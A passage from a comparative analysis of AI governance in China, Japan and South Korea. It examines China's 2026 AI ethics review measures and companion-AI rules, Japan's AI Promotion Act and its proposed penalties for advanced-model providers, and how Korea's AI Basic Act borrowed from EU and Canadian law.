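The text that does mention harmony is the most useful to follow in detail. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), ten government departments led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted it on 20 March 2026 and published it on 3 April. It took effect the same day. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the whole text in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

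Under Article 1, the purposes of the measures include promoting "fairness, justice, harmony, safety, and responsible innovation". The first four match the aims of the 2021 Norms in the same order, with *anquan* translated as safety rather than security. The fifth is also an aim of the Ministry of Science and Technology's general rules on ethics review in all the sciences, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023). Those rules do not mention harmony in their purpose clause or their principles. The 2026 drafters therefore seem to have combined a phrase from the AI ethics documents with an aim from the general rules. This is fairly good evidence that non-binding language influenced a later rule, although the clause it influenced creates no duty.

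The word "harmony" does not appear after Article 1. Article 3 lists seven principles, including human well-being, fairness, openness and the control of risk, but not harmony. The omission is probably deliberate, because the drafters revised this list. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, had principles on intellectual property and accountability. The final version dropped both and added privacy. Both versions mention harmony in the purpose clause but not in the principles.

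Article 15 contains the six criteria that reviewers apply:

- human well-being, including whether the benefits of a project justify its risks
- fairness, including steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation"
- controllability, including whether users can intervene in the system
- transparency and explainability
- accountability, including logs that let someone trace what happened
- privacy

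Five of the six criteria correspond to values listed separately in the 2019 principles. The first corresponds to the common well-being of humanity, which the 2019 principles included in the paragraph headed "harmony and friendliness". Part of what the committee meant by harmony therefore became a review criterion under another name, but "human-machine harmony", the more distinctively Chinese part of that paragraph, did not.

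The measures apply to projects that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Suppose a company wants to build a system that writes public health messages and decides which social media users receive them. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee, which must include experts in AI, ethics and law. If the company has no suitable committee, it hires an outside service centre. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, intended users and expected risks, and includes an emergency plan.

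At least five committee members meet to consider an application. Within 30 days of accepting it, they must approve it, approve it with changes or reject it, although they can extend this period in complex cases. If they reject it, they must give reasons, and the project leader then has three working days to appeal. If the grounds for appeal are sufficient, the committee has seven working days to decide again. Two members can review a low-risk project under a simplified procedure, and in a public emergency the whole review should take no more than 72 hours.

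This project would also need a second review, because it could influence public opinion. The measures have an annex of activities that require expert re-examination, with three entries:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk

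A provincial authority or a central government department appoints the experts, who check the committee's opinion and reply within another 30 days. The committee then considers their view and makes the final decision. The two reviews ordinarily take up to 60 days in total. After approval, the committee reviews listed projects again at least every six months and other projects every twelve, and it can suspend or end a project if the risks change.

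Suppose a committee member fears that the messages will set young residents against old ones, which is plainly a concern about social harmony. The member could raise it under human well-being, which covers a project's social value, or perhaps under fairness. Article 15 directs reviewers to "focus on" the six criteria, which may leave room for other concerns. But nothing in the procedure requires the committee to consider harmony, and a company rejected on that ground alone could fairly ask which criterion it had failed.

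The review also has a weakness that would remain even if harmony were a criterion. Article 26 says that expert re-examination may be unnecessary where a project already falls under registration or approval rules that include ethical requirements, such as those for generative AI. This exemption would most obviously apply to public-facing chatbots, so the CAC's rules can replace the ethics procedure where social discord is most likely.

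The measures are also weak on sanctions, because they set no fine of their own. Article 32 requires officials to punish breaches under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the law on scientific and technological progress and other rules. A company that leaked personal data during a project would clearly face a penalty under one of these laws, but it might be harder to punish a company whose only breach was failing to set up a committee, depending on whether any of the laws covers that omission.

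Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines and describes it as close to an approval process. That seems right for projects on the re-examination list. For other projects, the first and usually only reviewer is a committee that the applicant's employer appoints and funds, although the employer must ensure that the committee can work independently. The state news agency's English announcement, Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), uses the more modest term "trial guideline" for the measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May the ministry started a pilot programme in regions with national AI pilot zones to find practical ways of carrying out the reviews.

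### Does harmony bind through core socialist values?

There is still a good argument that the 2019 language mattered. Harmony is a core socialist value, generative AI services must uphold core socialist values, and regulators can suspend a service that does not. On this view, harmony became an enforceable duty, and a search for the word alone misses it.

The reply is formally correct, but the same reasoning would apply to freedom and democracy, which are on the same list. If the duty to uphold the list made each value enforceable, Chinese chatbots would also be legally required to uphold those two, and few people on either side of the argument believe that regulators apply it this way. *The Core Socialist Values*, a study of all twelve values, argues that the Party's use of such terms is "markedly different" from their meaning in liberal political thought. The list works as a single expression,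 and the authority that applies it decides what it means.

The rest of the clause makes that meaning clearer. Immediately after the duty to uphold the values, the generative AI measures prohibit content that includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, threats to national security, damage to the country's image, separatism, undermining social stability, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. Some of these prohibitions protect social harmony, especially those on ethnic hatred and social stability, while several others protect the state. The measures also describe all of this content as already prohibited by other laws, so deleting the reference to core socialist values would have changed little about what a chatbot may lawfully produce.

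Whether this is an ethical tradition or political control depends partly on whether the two can be separated in China. Carnegie China (2013) calls harmony the central traditional value and defines it as "proper and balanced coordination between things", which doesn't require censorship. Party leaders have openly described a different purpose for the list of core socialist values. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Core Socialist Values* quotes Hu Jintao, then the Party's leader, telling officials in 2012 to use the values to "guide social trends of thought and forge public consensus". Miao, in *Romanticising the Past*, treats the values as part of the Party's search for new sources of legitimacy. A paper on the Confucian revival from the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China, similarly predicts that official Confucianism will last because it suits the Party's public relations.

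*Creating a Virtuous Leviathan* offers a way to combine these views. It argues that under Xi Jinping the Party has merged law with morality to strengthen its own supremacy. In December 2016, the Central Committee issued guidance on building core socialist values into the whole legal system. If this account is right, the moral language is sincere in that officials do want people to behave well, and political because the Party decides what behaving well means.

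The dates also count against crediting the AI principles for the core socialist values in the CAC's AI rules. The Party announced those values in 2012 and began writing them into law generally in 2016, three years before the Governance Principles, which never mention them. The CAC would probably have included the values even if the expert committee had never met. A reader who had only the 2019 text would have expected the rules to impose a duty about harmony between humans and machines, but they imposed one about ideology.

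### Human-like AI services

The rules on human-like AI are the best evidence that the ethical tradition reached binding regulation. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. They do not cover customer service bots or work assistants. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, harm their real relationships or aim to replace social interaction. They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they must remind any user of the time after two hours of continuous use.

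These are duties about relationships between people, which is much closer to what Confucian writers meant by harmony than a ban on subversion is. Xin (辛, 2026) argues this in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin describes the American approach as procedural, in that the law treats the AI as a neutral tool, leaves adults to decide what relationship they want with it, and intervenes mainly to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide. The Chinese approach starts from the user's vulnerability, places the risk within a network of family and social ties, and requires designers to build values into the product. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that an official commentator on the draft, Li Qiangzhi of a state research academy, described the ultimate goal as harmonious coexistence between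 humans and AI.

The American laws also show that concern about these products doesn't require a tradition of harmony. New York requires companion services to tell users repeatedly that they are talking to an AI. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and safeguards against sexual content for minors. Culture might explain the choice of remedy, since China banned a type of relationship for minors while the two states mostly required warnings and safeguards. But even this is uncertain, because China also limits other online activities for minors and may simply have extended a familiar method.

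The changes between the December 2025 draft and the final text help to distinguish the influence of cultural tradition from that of political control. The draft required providers to train their models on data that was consistent with core socialist values and reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture". The final text keeps only the requirement on socialist values. It also drops a ban on simulating relatives for elderly users, one of the draft's most recognisably Confucian provisions. Content that "runs counter to the core socialist values" became a separate item in the list of prohibited content, next to subversion and "historical nihilism", the official term for unwelcome accounts of Party history.

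The drafters dropped "excellent traditional culture" but kept the political formula "core socialist values." They may have dropped the first phrase because it is hard to test for in a dataset, and Geopolitechs had pointed out that companies would struggle to turn either requirement into practical steps. But "core socialist values" is no easier to test for, so this difficulty alone doesn't explain the choice.

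Where no other law sets a penalty for a breach, regulators can stop the provider from registering new users. In serious cases, they can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan. If the breach has harmed someone's life or health, the fine is between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (at most about $29,000). These fines are trivial for a large company, so the main penalty is the threat of having to stop the service.

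### What the regulator enforced in 2026

The CAC enforces its rules largely through campaigns called Qinglang, roughly "clear and bright". DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* lists core socialist values among the stated aims of a 2022 campaign to enforce the recommendation rules. The campaign that began in April 2026 focused on AI and had two phases with different targets.

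The first phase mostly concerned whether products complied with the rules. Wang (王, 2026), in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, lists its targets as unregistered models, weak safety reviews and content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. The second phase concerned what people did with AI. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Its examples of penalised accounts include some that used face and voice swapping to imitate public figures.

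| | Phase one (results in July) | Phase two (results to 2 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products acted against | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |

The figures for the second phase cover only that phase, though they are often presented as totals for the whole campaign. Their count of items is lower than the count for the first phase alone, so it can't be a total. HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives both sets of figures. If the two counts do not overlap, the campaign removed about 11.6 million items and acted against about 75,000 accounts. The first phase dealt with nearly six times as many products as the second, but just over half as many accounts.

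Most of these targets would be familiar to a regulator in Brussels or London, but the use of AI to distort classic works and produce "digital slop" would not. It comes first in the CAC's list of typical cases, in Xinhua's *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026), and it shows officials protecting cultural heritage directly. An earlier drive against such distortions covered about 23,000 videos and just over a hundred accounts, according to an HKCNA headline, so the scale was probably small.

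Political content comes first in the list of prohibitions for generative AI but is missing from the publicised cases. Its absence doesn't show that those prohibitions go unenforced, because chatbot companies told to tighten their review of training data and outputs will block most such content before it reaches the public, leaving little for a campaign to remove. The regulator may also prefer to publicise cases that the public supports. All the figures come from the CAC, they count items of very different importance, and they do not show how often companies paid fines. They are good evidence that the rules on AI content are enforced, but weak evidence of which values that enforcement protects.

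### The Cybersecurity Law and a possible AI law

The rules discussed so far are ministry and agency regulations, most of which rely on statutes for their heavier penalties. The most important of these statutes is the Cybersecurity Law, which has included an article on AI since its amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20, as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, "improve ethical norms" and strengthen the monitoring of risks. It requires nothing of companies and doesn't mention harmony. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) summarises it mainly as an affirmation of support for AI development. Another new article places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

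The amended fines show priorities more clearly. At the lower levels, which presumably cover most cases, the law punishes a failure to control content more heavily than a failure to maintain security. A company that neglects ordinary network security faces a first fine of up to 50,000 yuan. One that fails to stop and remove prohibited information faces a first fine of up to 500,000 yuan, and up to 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. The highest fines, up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), apply when either failure has particularly severe consequences.

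China still has no general AI law, and the government's plans for one have changed more than once. A legal guide from Chambers said China had moved away from earlier plans for a standalone statute. In March 2026 the national legislature promised only further research on AI legislation in its work report, according to China Daily. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The official English summary of the same plans, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), did not mention it.

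The latest and strongest signal is a plan to speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, which Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported after a press conference by the state planning commission on 3 November. Three days later, the legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, but none on AI. It did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

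So far, China has strictly controlled public content and has not passed a general AI statute, as Fung and Etienne's narrower reading of harmony predicted. That reading also predicted soft guidance for industry, which fits the ethics review better than the registration duties and service bans that the CAC imposes on the same companies.

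## Why did Japan choose a law without penalties, and why does it now plan to add them?

By early December 2026, the government had not yet sent parliament the bill that would add penalties to Japan's AI Promotion Act, so officials still cannot fine any company under the Act.

### From the 2019 principles to the 2025 Act

For just over six years after publishing its Social Principles, Japan relied on guidelines. The main ones are the AI Guidelines for Business, which first appeared in 2024 and give voluntary advice to companies that develop, provide or use AI.

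People close to the government were already asking whether guidelines would be enough for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In February 2024, Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (殿村, 岡田, 2024) compared how Europe, the United States and China were regulating such models in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, and asked whether Japan needed legislation too. The group, four lawyers and a professor, was working with a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Two months later, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) adopted the slogan of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. That May, the government AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) included sections on when hard law should apply and on developers of high-risk AI.

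In December 2024, an expert panel recommended legislation only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, and warned that excessive regulation could hold back innovation, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). But it wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information. In January, government officials said the bill would leave out penalties and improvement orders, according to Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025). They planned instead to investigate serious cases, such as crimes and human rights violations, and publish the names of the companies responsible.

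Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September, according to Cabinet Office slides from that November. *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*, by 矢倉, アルバグリ and colleagues at the law firm White & Case (2026), describes the Act as no major departure from the earlier soft-law policy.

### What the Act requires

Article 7 applies to any business that develops, provides or uses AI products. In the official English translation, such a business "is to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, and it "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), Article 7 is effectively the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies.

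Under Article 16, the state collects information on how people develop and use AI, analyses cases where improper use has infringed citizens' rights, and then gives companies guidance, advice and information or takes "other necessary measures". The article does not mention publishing names, though "other necessary measures" may allow it. Neither article has a penalty, so a company that ignores an official's questions may be breaching its duty to cooperate but faces no consequence under the Act.

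Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The government issued them in December 2025, and the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes them as voluntary and risk-based. One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to assume they can do nothing, because these guidelines and the business guidelines (version 1.2 since March 2026) set the standard of conduct that the Act does not specify.

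The 2019 values are hard to find in this text. Neither human-centredness nor dignity appears in the purpose clause or the basic principles. The stated purpose is better lives for citizens and a sound economy, and the principles add research capacity, international competitiveness and national security. Article 3 includes transparency, but as something for public policy to secure, with no specific disclosure duty for companies. Education, another heading from 2019, became a duty of the state in Article 15.

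Human-centredness, Japan's best-known AI value, does not appear in the Act's purpose clause, unless "the improvement of citizens' lives" is a version of it. Harmony does appear in the purpose clause of a Chinese regulation. If human-centredness means making life more convenient, the Act does carry out the principle, but it does so by promoting AI, and the principle cannot be enforced against anyone.

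### Why leave out penalties?

The government's own explanation was mainly economic. In the official English outline from Japanese Law Translation, the stated need for the law begins: "Japan is lagging behind in AI development and use." Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, twelfth in the world and roughly a hundredth of the American figure. That comparison comes from the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, which also cites these surveys:

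| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies using it for work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

The first two rows support promoting AI and the last two support regulating it, and officials used both arguments to justify the same Act. If Japan's government had simply followed public opinion, it would have had more reason to include penalties than the other three governments.

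Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed why Japan chose to promote AI. They attribute the choice to Japan's ageing population, labour shortages from nursing to construction, and old computer systems whose engineers are about to retire, according to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. Yokoyama says the urgency comes from "the economic and social cost of AI going unused".

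The same review gives the best version of the cultural explanation. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through administrative guidance, which consists of recommendations with no legal force. Companies care about their reputation for compliance, and ministries work closely with organised business. Wang and Yokoyama argue that voluntary guidelines can constrain companies in practice under these conditions. A fine would add little if companies already do what the ministry recommends, and it might damage a relationship that produces agreement more easily than a court would.

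Another cultural explanation, that the Japanese are at ease with machines and so feel less need to control them, is weak because the surveys in the table show a public that distrusts AI and wants it regulated. Wang and Yokoyama found that Japanese respondents score among the highest on tests of AI knowledge and the lowest on confidence in their own understanding. Gal did find that Japanese popular culture treats AI more like a partner than Korean or Chinese culture does, but this attitude evidently doesn't extend to the systems a legislature has to deal with.

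The two remaining explanations, economics and administrative guidance, fit together fairly well. Low adoption explains why the government wanted to promote AI, and its habit of guidance explains why it thought it could do so without giving up control. But the explanations predict different changes over time. If the government left out penalties mainly because it feared slowing adoption, the case against them should weaken as adoption rises. If it left them out mainly because it trusted companies to comply voluntarily, the case should weaken when companies stop complying.

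Personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act passed, and trial use within companies approached international levels, although small firms still lagged far behind large ones. Some companies also refused to cooperate with officials.

### How the government came to propose penalties

A supplementary provision of the Act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international and social developments, and to act if necessary. In June 2026, about six months after the first version of the national AI plan, officials published a draft revision. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft highlighted AI-enabled cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July, promising "active and constant review" of the AI rules, including the Act.

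The review then took about a month. The Cabinet Office gave it to a group of seven made up of three academics, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Three of them had co-written the LDP slides of February 2024. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site, describes the first two meetings in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

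On 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the group that the debate could no longer be only about whether to tighten or loosen regulation. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) had made a similar point in May, calling for a shift from "strength of regulation" to "design of trust". Members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas and failed in others, and one suggested that some disclosure might now need binding law. Another pointed out that Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is unclear whether officials can ask for reports when harm is only likely. More cautious members did not want an AI law to take on problems that privacy law or sector rules already cover, and they feared that companies unsure whether the law applied to them would hold back.

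On 11 November, officials proposed limiting the new law to a few specific risks from AI systems above a certain level of performance. They judged the need for binding law to be strong only for those risks from those systems, and existing laws and guidelines would handle everything else. The proposal included a duty to make the AI safe, reports to the government, a power to recommend changes, and a power to issue orders with penalties for disobeying them. Two days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told a conference organised by the French government that Japan would review the AI Act and related rules.

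On 18 November, the group considered a fuller draft in writing, without meeting. The draft split the reporting duty into two parts, so that companies would report serious harm when it happened and officials could also demand information. It also gave Japan's AI Safety Institute a larger role. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the draft rejected direct penalties for anything a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI, and favoured "indirect" ones for companies that defy the government.

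On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* describes a duty on providers of advanced AI to prevent cyberattacks, apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. According to a Kyodo report that Sina carried in Chinese, providers would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons, and prevent them from unexpectedly doing things like breaking into another company's servers. The duties would apply to companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and whose AI could cause a serious accident. People who only use AI would face no penalty.

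### How an indirect penalty would work

Suppose a foreign company runs a chatbot that is popular in Japan, and criminals use it to break into a hospital's network. Today, officials can ask the company what happened and give it advice, but the company can decline to answer. Under the proposal, the company would have to report the incident. If officials thought its safeguards were inadequate, they would recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, they could order the improvements, and if it defied the order, it would face a penalty.

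A company with poor safeguards that obeyed the first recommendation would face no penalty under this law, however much harm the hospital suffered. The duty is enforceable, but the penalty protects the government's authority more than it punishes unsafe AI. The 18 November draft was a little unclear about which steps come before a penalty. One passage attached penalties to ignoring a recommendation, while the draft's list of contents attached them to breaching an order or the reporting duty. In Kyodo's account of the final outline, a company can be penalized for inadequate safeguards only after a recommendation and then an order.

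The size of the penalties is unconfirmed. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also mentions on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and a power to name companies publicly. The 18 November draft left the type and maximum of the penalties open, and neither Jiji Press nor Kyodo gave figures in their reports of the final outline. The reported maximums are plausible, since Japan's privacy law adopted the same two in 2020 for defying an order.

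If the figures are right, the fine would be small by European standards. The working group's comparison lists maximum fines of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros for general-purpose models in the EU, and $1 million under American state laws such as California's. At 3 percent, a company with sales of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, about 480 times the reported Japanese maximum. Such a company might well worry more about being publicly named, or about a manager facing prison, than about the Japanese fine.

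Officials also have not said how capable a model must be before the duties apply, or how they would enforce those duties abroad. The EU presumes that models trained with at least 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and the American state laws start at 10^26, but a member of the working group argued that computing needs will fall and that Japan should measure capabilities as well. The 18 November draft says that foreign services "should naturally" be covered if people in Japan use them to a certain extent, but it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the country.

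### The government's reasons

The working group's draft gives three main reasons for acting. Concern had grown during 2026 that people would misuse AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that AI systems might cause serious harm by behaving unexpectedly. California and the EU already placed duties on developers. And some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16.

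The last reason matters most to the cultural account because the 2025 Act depended on cooperation. The draft doesn't name the companies or the inquiries. If the companies were foreign, administrative guidance may still work as described within Japan, just not on foreign companies. If Japanese companies refused too, confidence in voluntary compliance was misplaced even at home. The government's concern with foreign providers makes the first possibility somewhat more likely. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), which relays an earlier Kyodo report, says the aim is to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to consult, and raises the question of how to protect Japanese users if American developers come under the rules.

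### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office withheld the slides of Sakana AI and OpenAI and published the rest.

Anthropic asked for binding rules, calling voluntary action by developers "insufficient". It supported government oversight as long as this applied only to developers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a "rigid approach". SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model company, was mostly worried that Japanese firms would be burdened by rules that foreign firms could escape.

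| Request | Company | The draft a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only for the most advanced models | Anthropic | Accepted, with the threshold left open |
| A risk report every six months | Anthropic | Not among the listed duties |
| One evaluation and one report that several countries accept | Anthropic | A general aim of consistency with foreign rules |
| No duties before a model's release | Google | Not settled |
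| Incident reports only for serious harm that has occurred in Japan | Google | Partly accepted, but officials could also demand information when serious harm is likely |
| No duplication of existing incident reports | Google | Accepted as an aim |
| Limits on handing over trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Accepted as a consideration |
| The same rules for foreign services | SB Intuitions | Accepted for services with enough use in Japan |

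The large overlap could be an example of Japanese consensus-building, but the dates give some reason for caution. Officials presented the basic structure of duties, reports, recommendations and orders at the same meeting where the companies spoke, so the hearing can't have produced it. Members of the working group had also raised the problem of foreign companies two weeks earlier. The companies probably had more influence on the safeguards for business than on the decision to legislate. Governments everywhere also consult large companies before regulating them, so the consultation alone is poor evidence of a national style.

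### Has Japan changed its approach?

There is a strong case that Japan's policy changed for reasons other than its stated values. In January 2025 the government decided against penalties and improvement orders, but less than two years later it proposed both. It issued no new statement of values in between, and human-centredness is equally compatible with both policies. Someone who knew only the 2019 principles could not have predicted the change. The officials who proposed it cited new dangers, foreign laws and uncooperative companies.

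The 18 November draft also supports a good case for continuity. It says that regulating the development and use of AI as such is "not appropriate" and that there is "no need to change" the basic policy of promotion, and it rejects a general law covering all AI risks. Companies that only build another provider's AI into their own products would probably have lighter duties. Promotion also continues outside the draft. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government would review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make AI easier to use.

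Under the proposal, officials would still begin with a recommendation and hope the company follows it, as in administrative guidance, but they could resort to penalties if it didn't. This approach isn't specific to AI or to human-centred values. Japan's privacy law also moves from recommendations to orders and then to penalties, and it could have served as a model for the AI bill.

In July 2026, before the working group on AI had met, parliament added administrative fines to the privacy law, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). The law also applies to foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan when selling to them. Since parliament was willing to fine companies over personal data, a general Japanese reluctance to punish companies cannot be the reason the AI Act had no penalties.

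The government still uses soft law where it thinks the stakes are lower. In August 2026 it drafted a code under the AI Act that asks companies to disclose how they collect training data. Companies that do not comply are asked to explain why but face no penalty, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, reports that the government adopted the code soon afterwards and that some of the public were sceptical because it lacks force. Transparency remains voluntary under this code, but protection against cyberattacks may become compulsory within a year or so. The 2019 principles included both transparency and security, and nothing in them suggested that security would be the first of their values to get a penalty in the AI Act.

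## Did Korea's ethics principles shape its AI law?

Korea's ethics standards of December 2020 set out three basic principles: human dignity, the common good and the fitness of technology for its purpose. Only the first appears in the purpose clause of the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. That clause, Article 1, aims to "protect human rights and dignity", improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

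The shared word is weak evidence that the standards influenced the Act. Article 10 of Korea's constitution already guarantees human worth and dignity, so the drafters could have found the word there. The government also wrote the standards to follow a global trend that included the OECD's recommendation and the EU group's guidelines, according to *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020), a newsletter from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. A Korean duty that resembles both the standards and a European law may therefore have come from Europe, either directly or through the standards.

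Many legislators also contributed to the Act. The first bill predated the standards, and a more comprehensive one followed in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed its AI Act. By November 2024, members of the new parliament had introduced 20 AI bills, and a subcommittee merged them into one text, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The EU's law had then been in force for three months. Kim (김윤명, 2024), in *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스*, cited the EU law as the example of a general shift from voluntary ethics to regulation.

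### Where each duty came from

The "closest model" in the table is a judgement based on wording, dates and what scholars have written, because resemblance alone doesn't prove copying.

| Duty on companies | Closest model | How a breach can lead to a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI (Article 31) | EU AI Act | Directly |
| Label AI-generated content (Article 31) | EU AI Act | Only if the company defies an order |
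| Manage the risks of the largest models (Article 32) | EU AI Act, with an American threshold | Only if the company defies an order |
| Supervise, explain and document high-impact AI (Article 34) | EU AI Act and a Canadian bill | Only if the company defies an order |
| Try to assess effects on basic rights (Article 35) | European idea, with an incentive from industrial policy | No fine |
| Appoint a domestic representative (Article 36) | Korean privacy law | Directly |

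Korea's law defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in certain areas, such as health care, hiring and lending. An analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, finds that the law has articles similar to those in the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, including the definition of high-impact AI and the distinction between developers and deployers. The term "high-impact" matches the Canadian bill, which lapsed in January 2025 before becoming law, while the EU uses "high-risk".

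The list of areas draws more on Korean law. Eight of the ten areas in the Act refer to an existing Korean statute, such as the Energy Act or the Drinking Water Management Act. The drafters seem to have borrowed the category from abroad and filled it with sectors that Korean ministries already regulated.

Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and ensure that people supervise it. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists European counterparts for most of these duties, though the EU's list is longer and includes data quality, automatic logs and cybersecurity. Under the 2020 standards, AI should not harm people's lives or their mental and physical health. The European rules also protect health and safety, so this overlap can't show which text the drafters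 used.

The Act requires companies only to "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights. But when government agencies buy high-impact AI, they must give priority to products that have been assessed. This rule uses public purchasing, a tool of industrial policy, to encourage the protection of rights. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this use of purchasing relatively novel.

The labeling rule is the clearest sign that Korea's law borrowed from abroad. Companies must tell users when sounds, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality come from AI, but they may label artistic works in a way that does not hinder expression or appreciation. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has the same exception, letting them label such works in a way that does not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Two legislatures working separately would be unlikely to write the same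 exception in nearly the same words. The Korean definition of an AI system, with its "various levels of autonomy and adaptability", also follows the OECD's.

For the largest models, Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. The training compute threshold is 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That matches the American figure and is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face extra duties in the EU, but in Korea only if it was high-impact. No one could have predicted this threshold from the 2020 values. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light technology regulation, lists "blunt regulatory triggers" among the Act's flaws.

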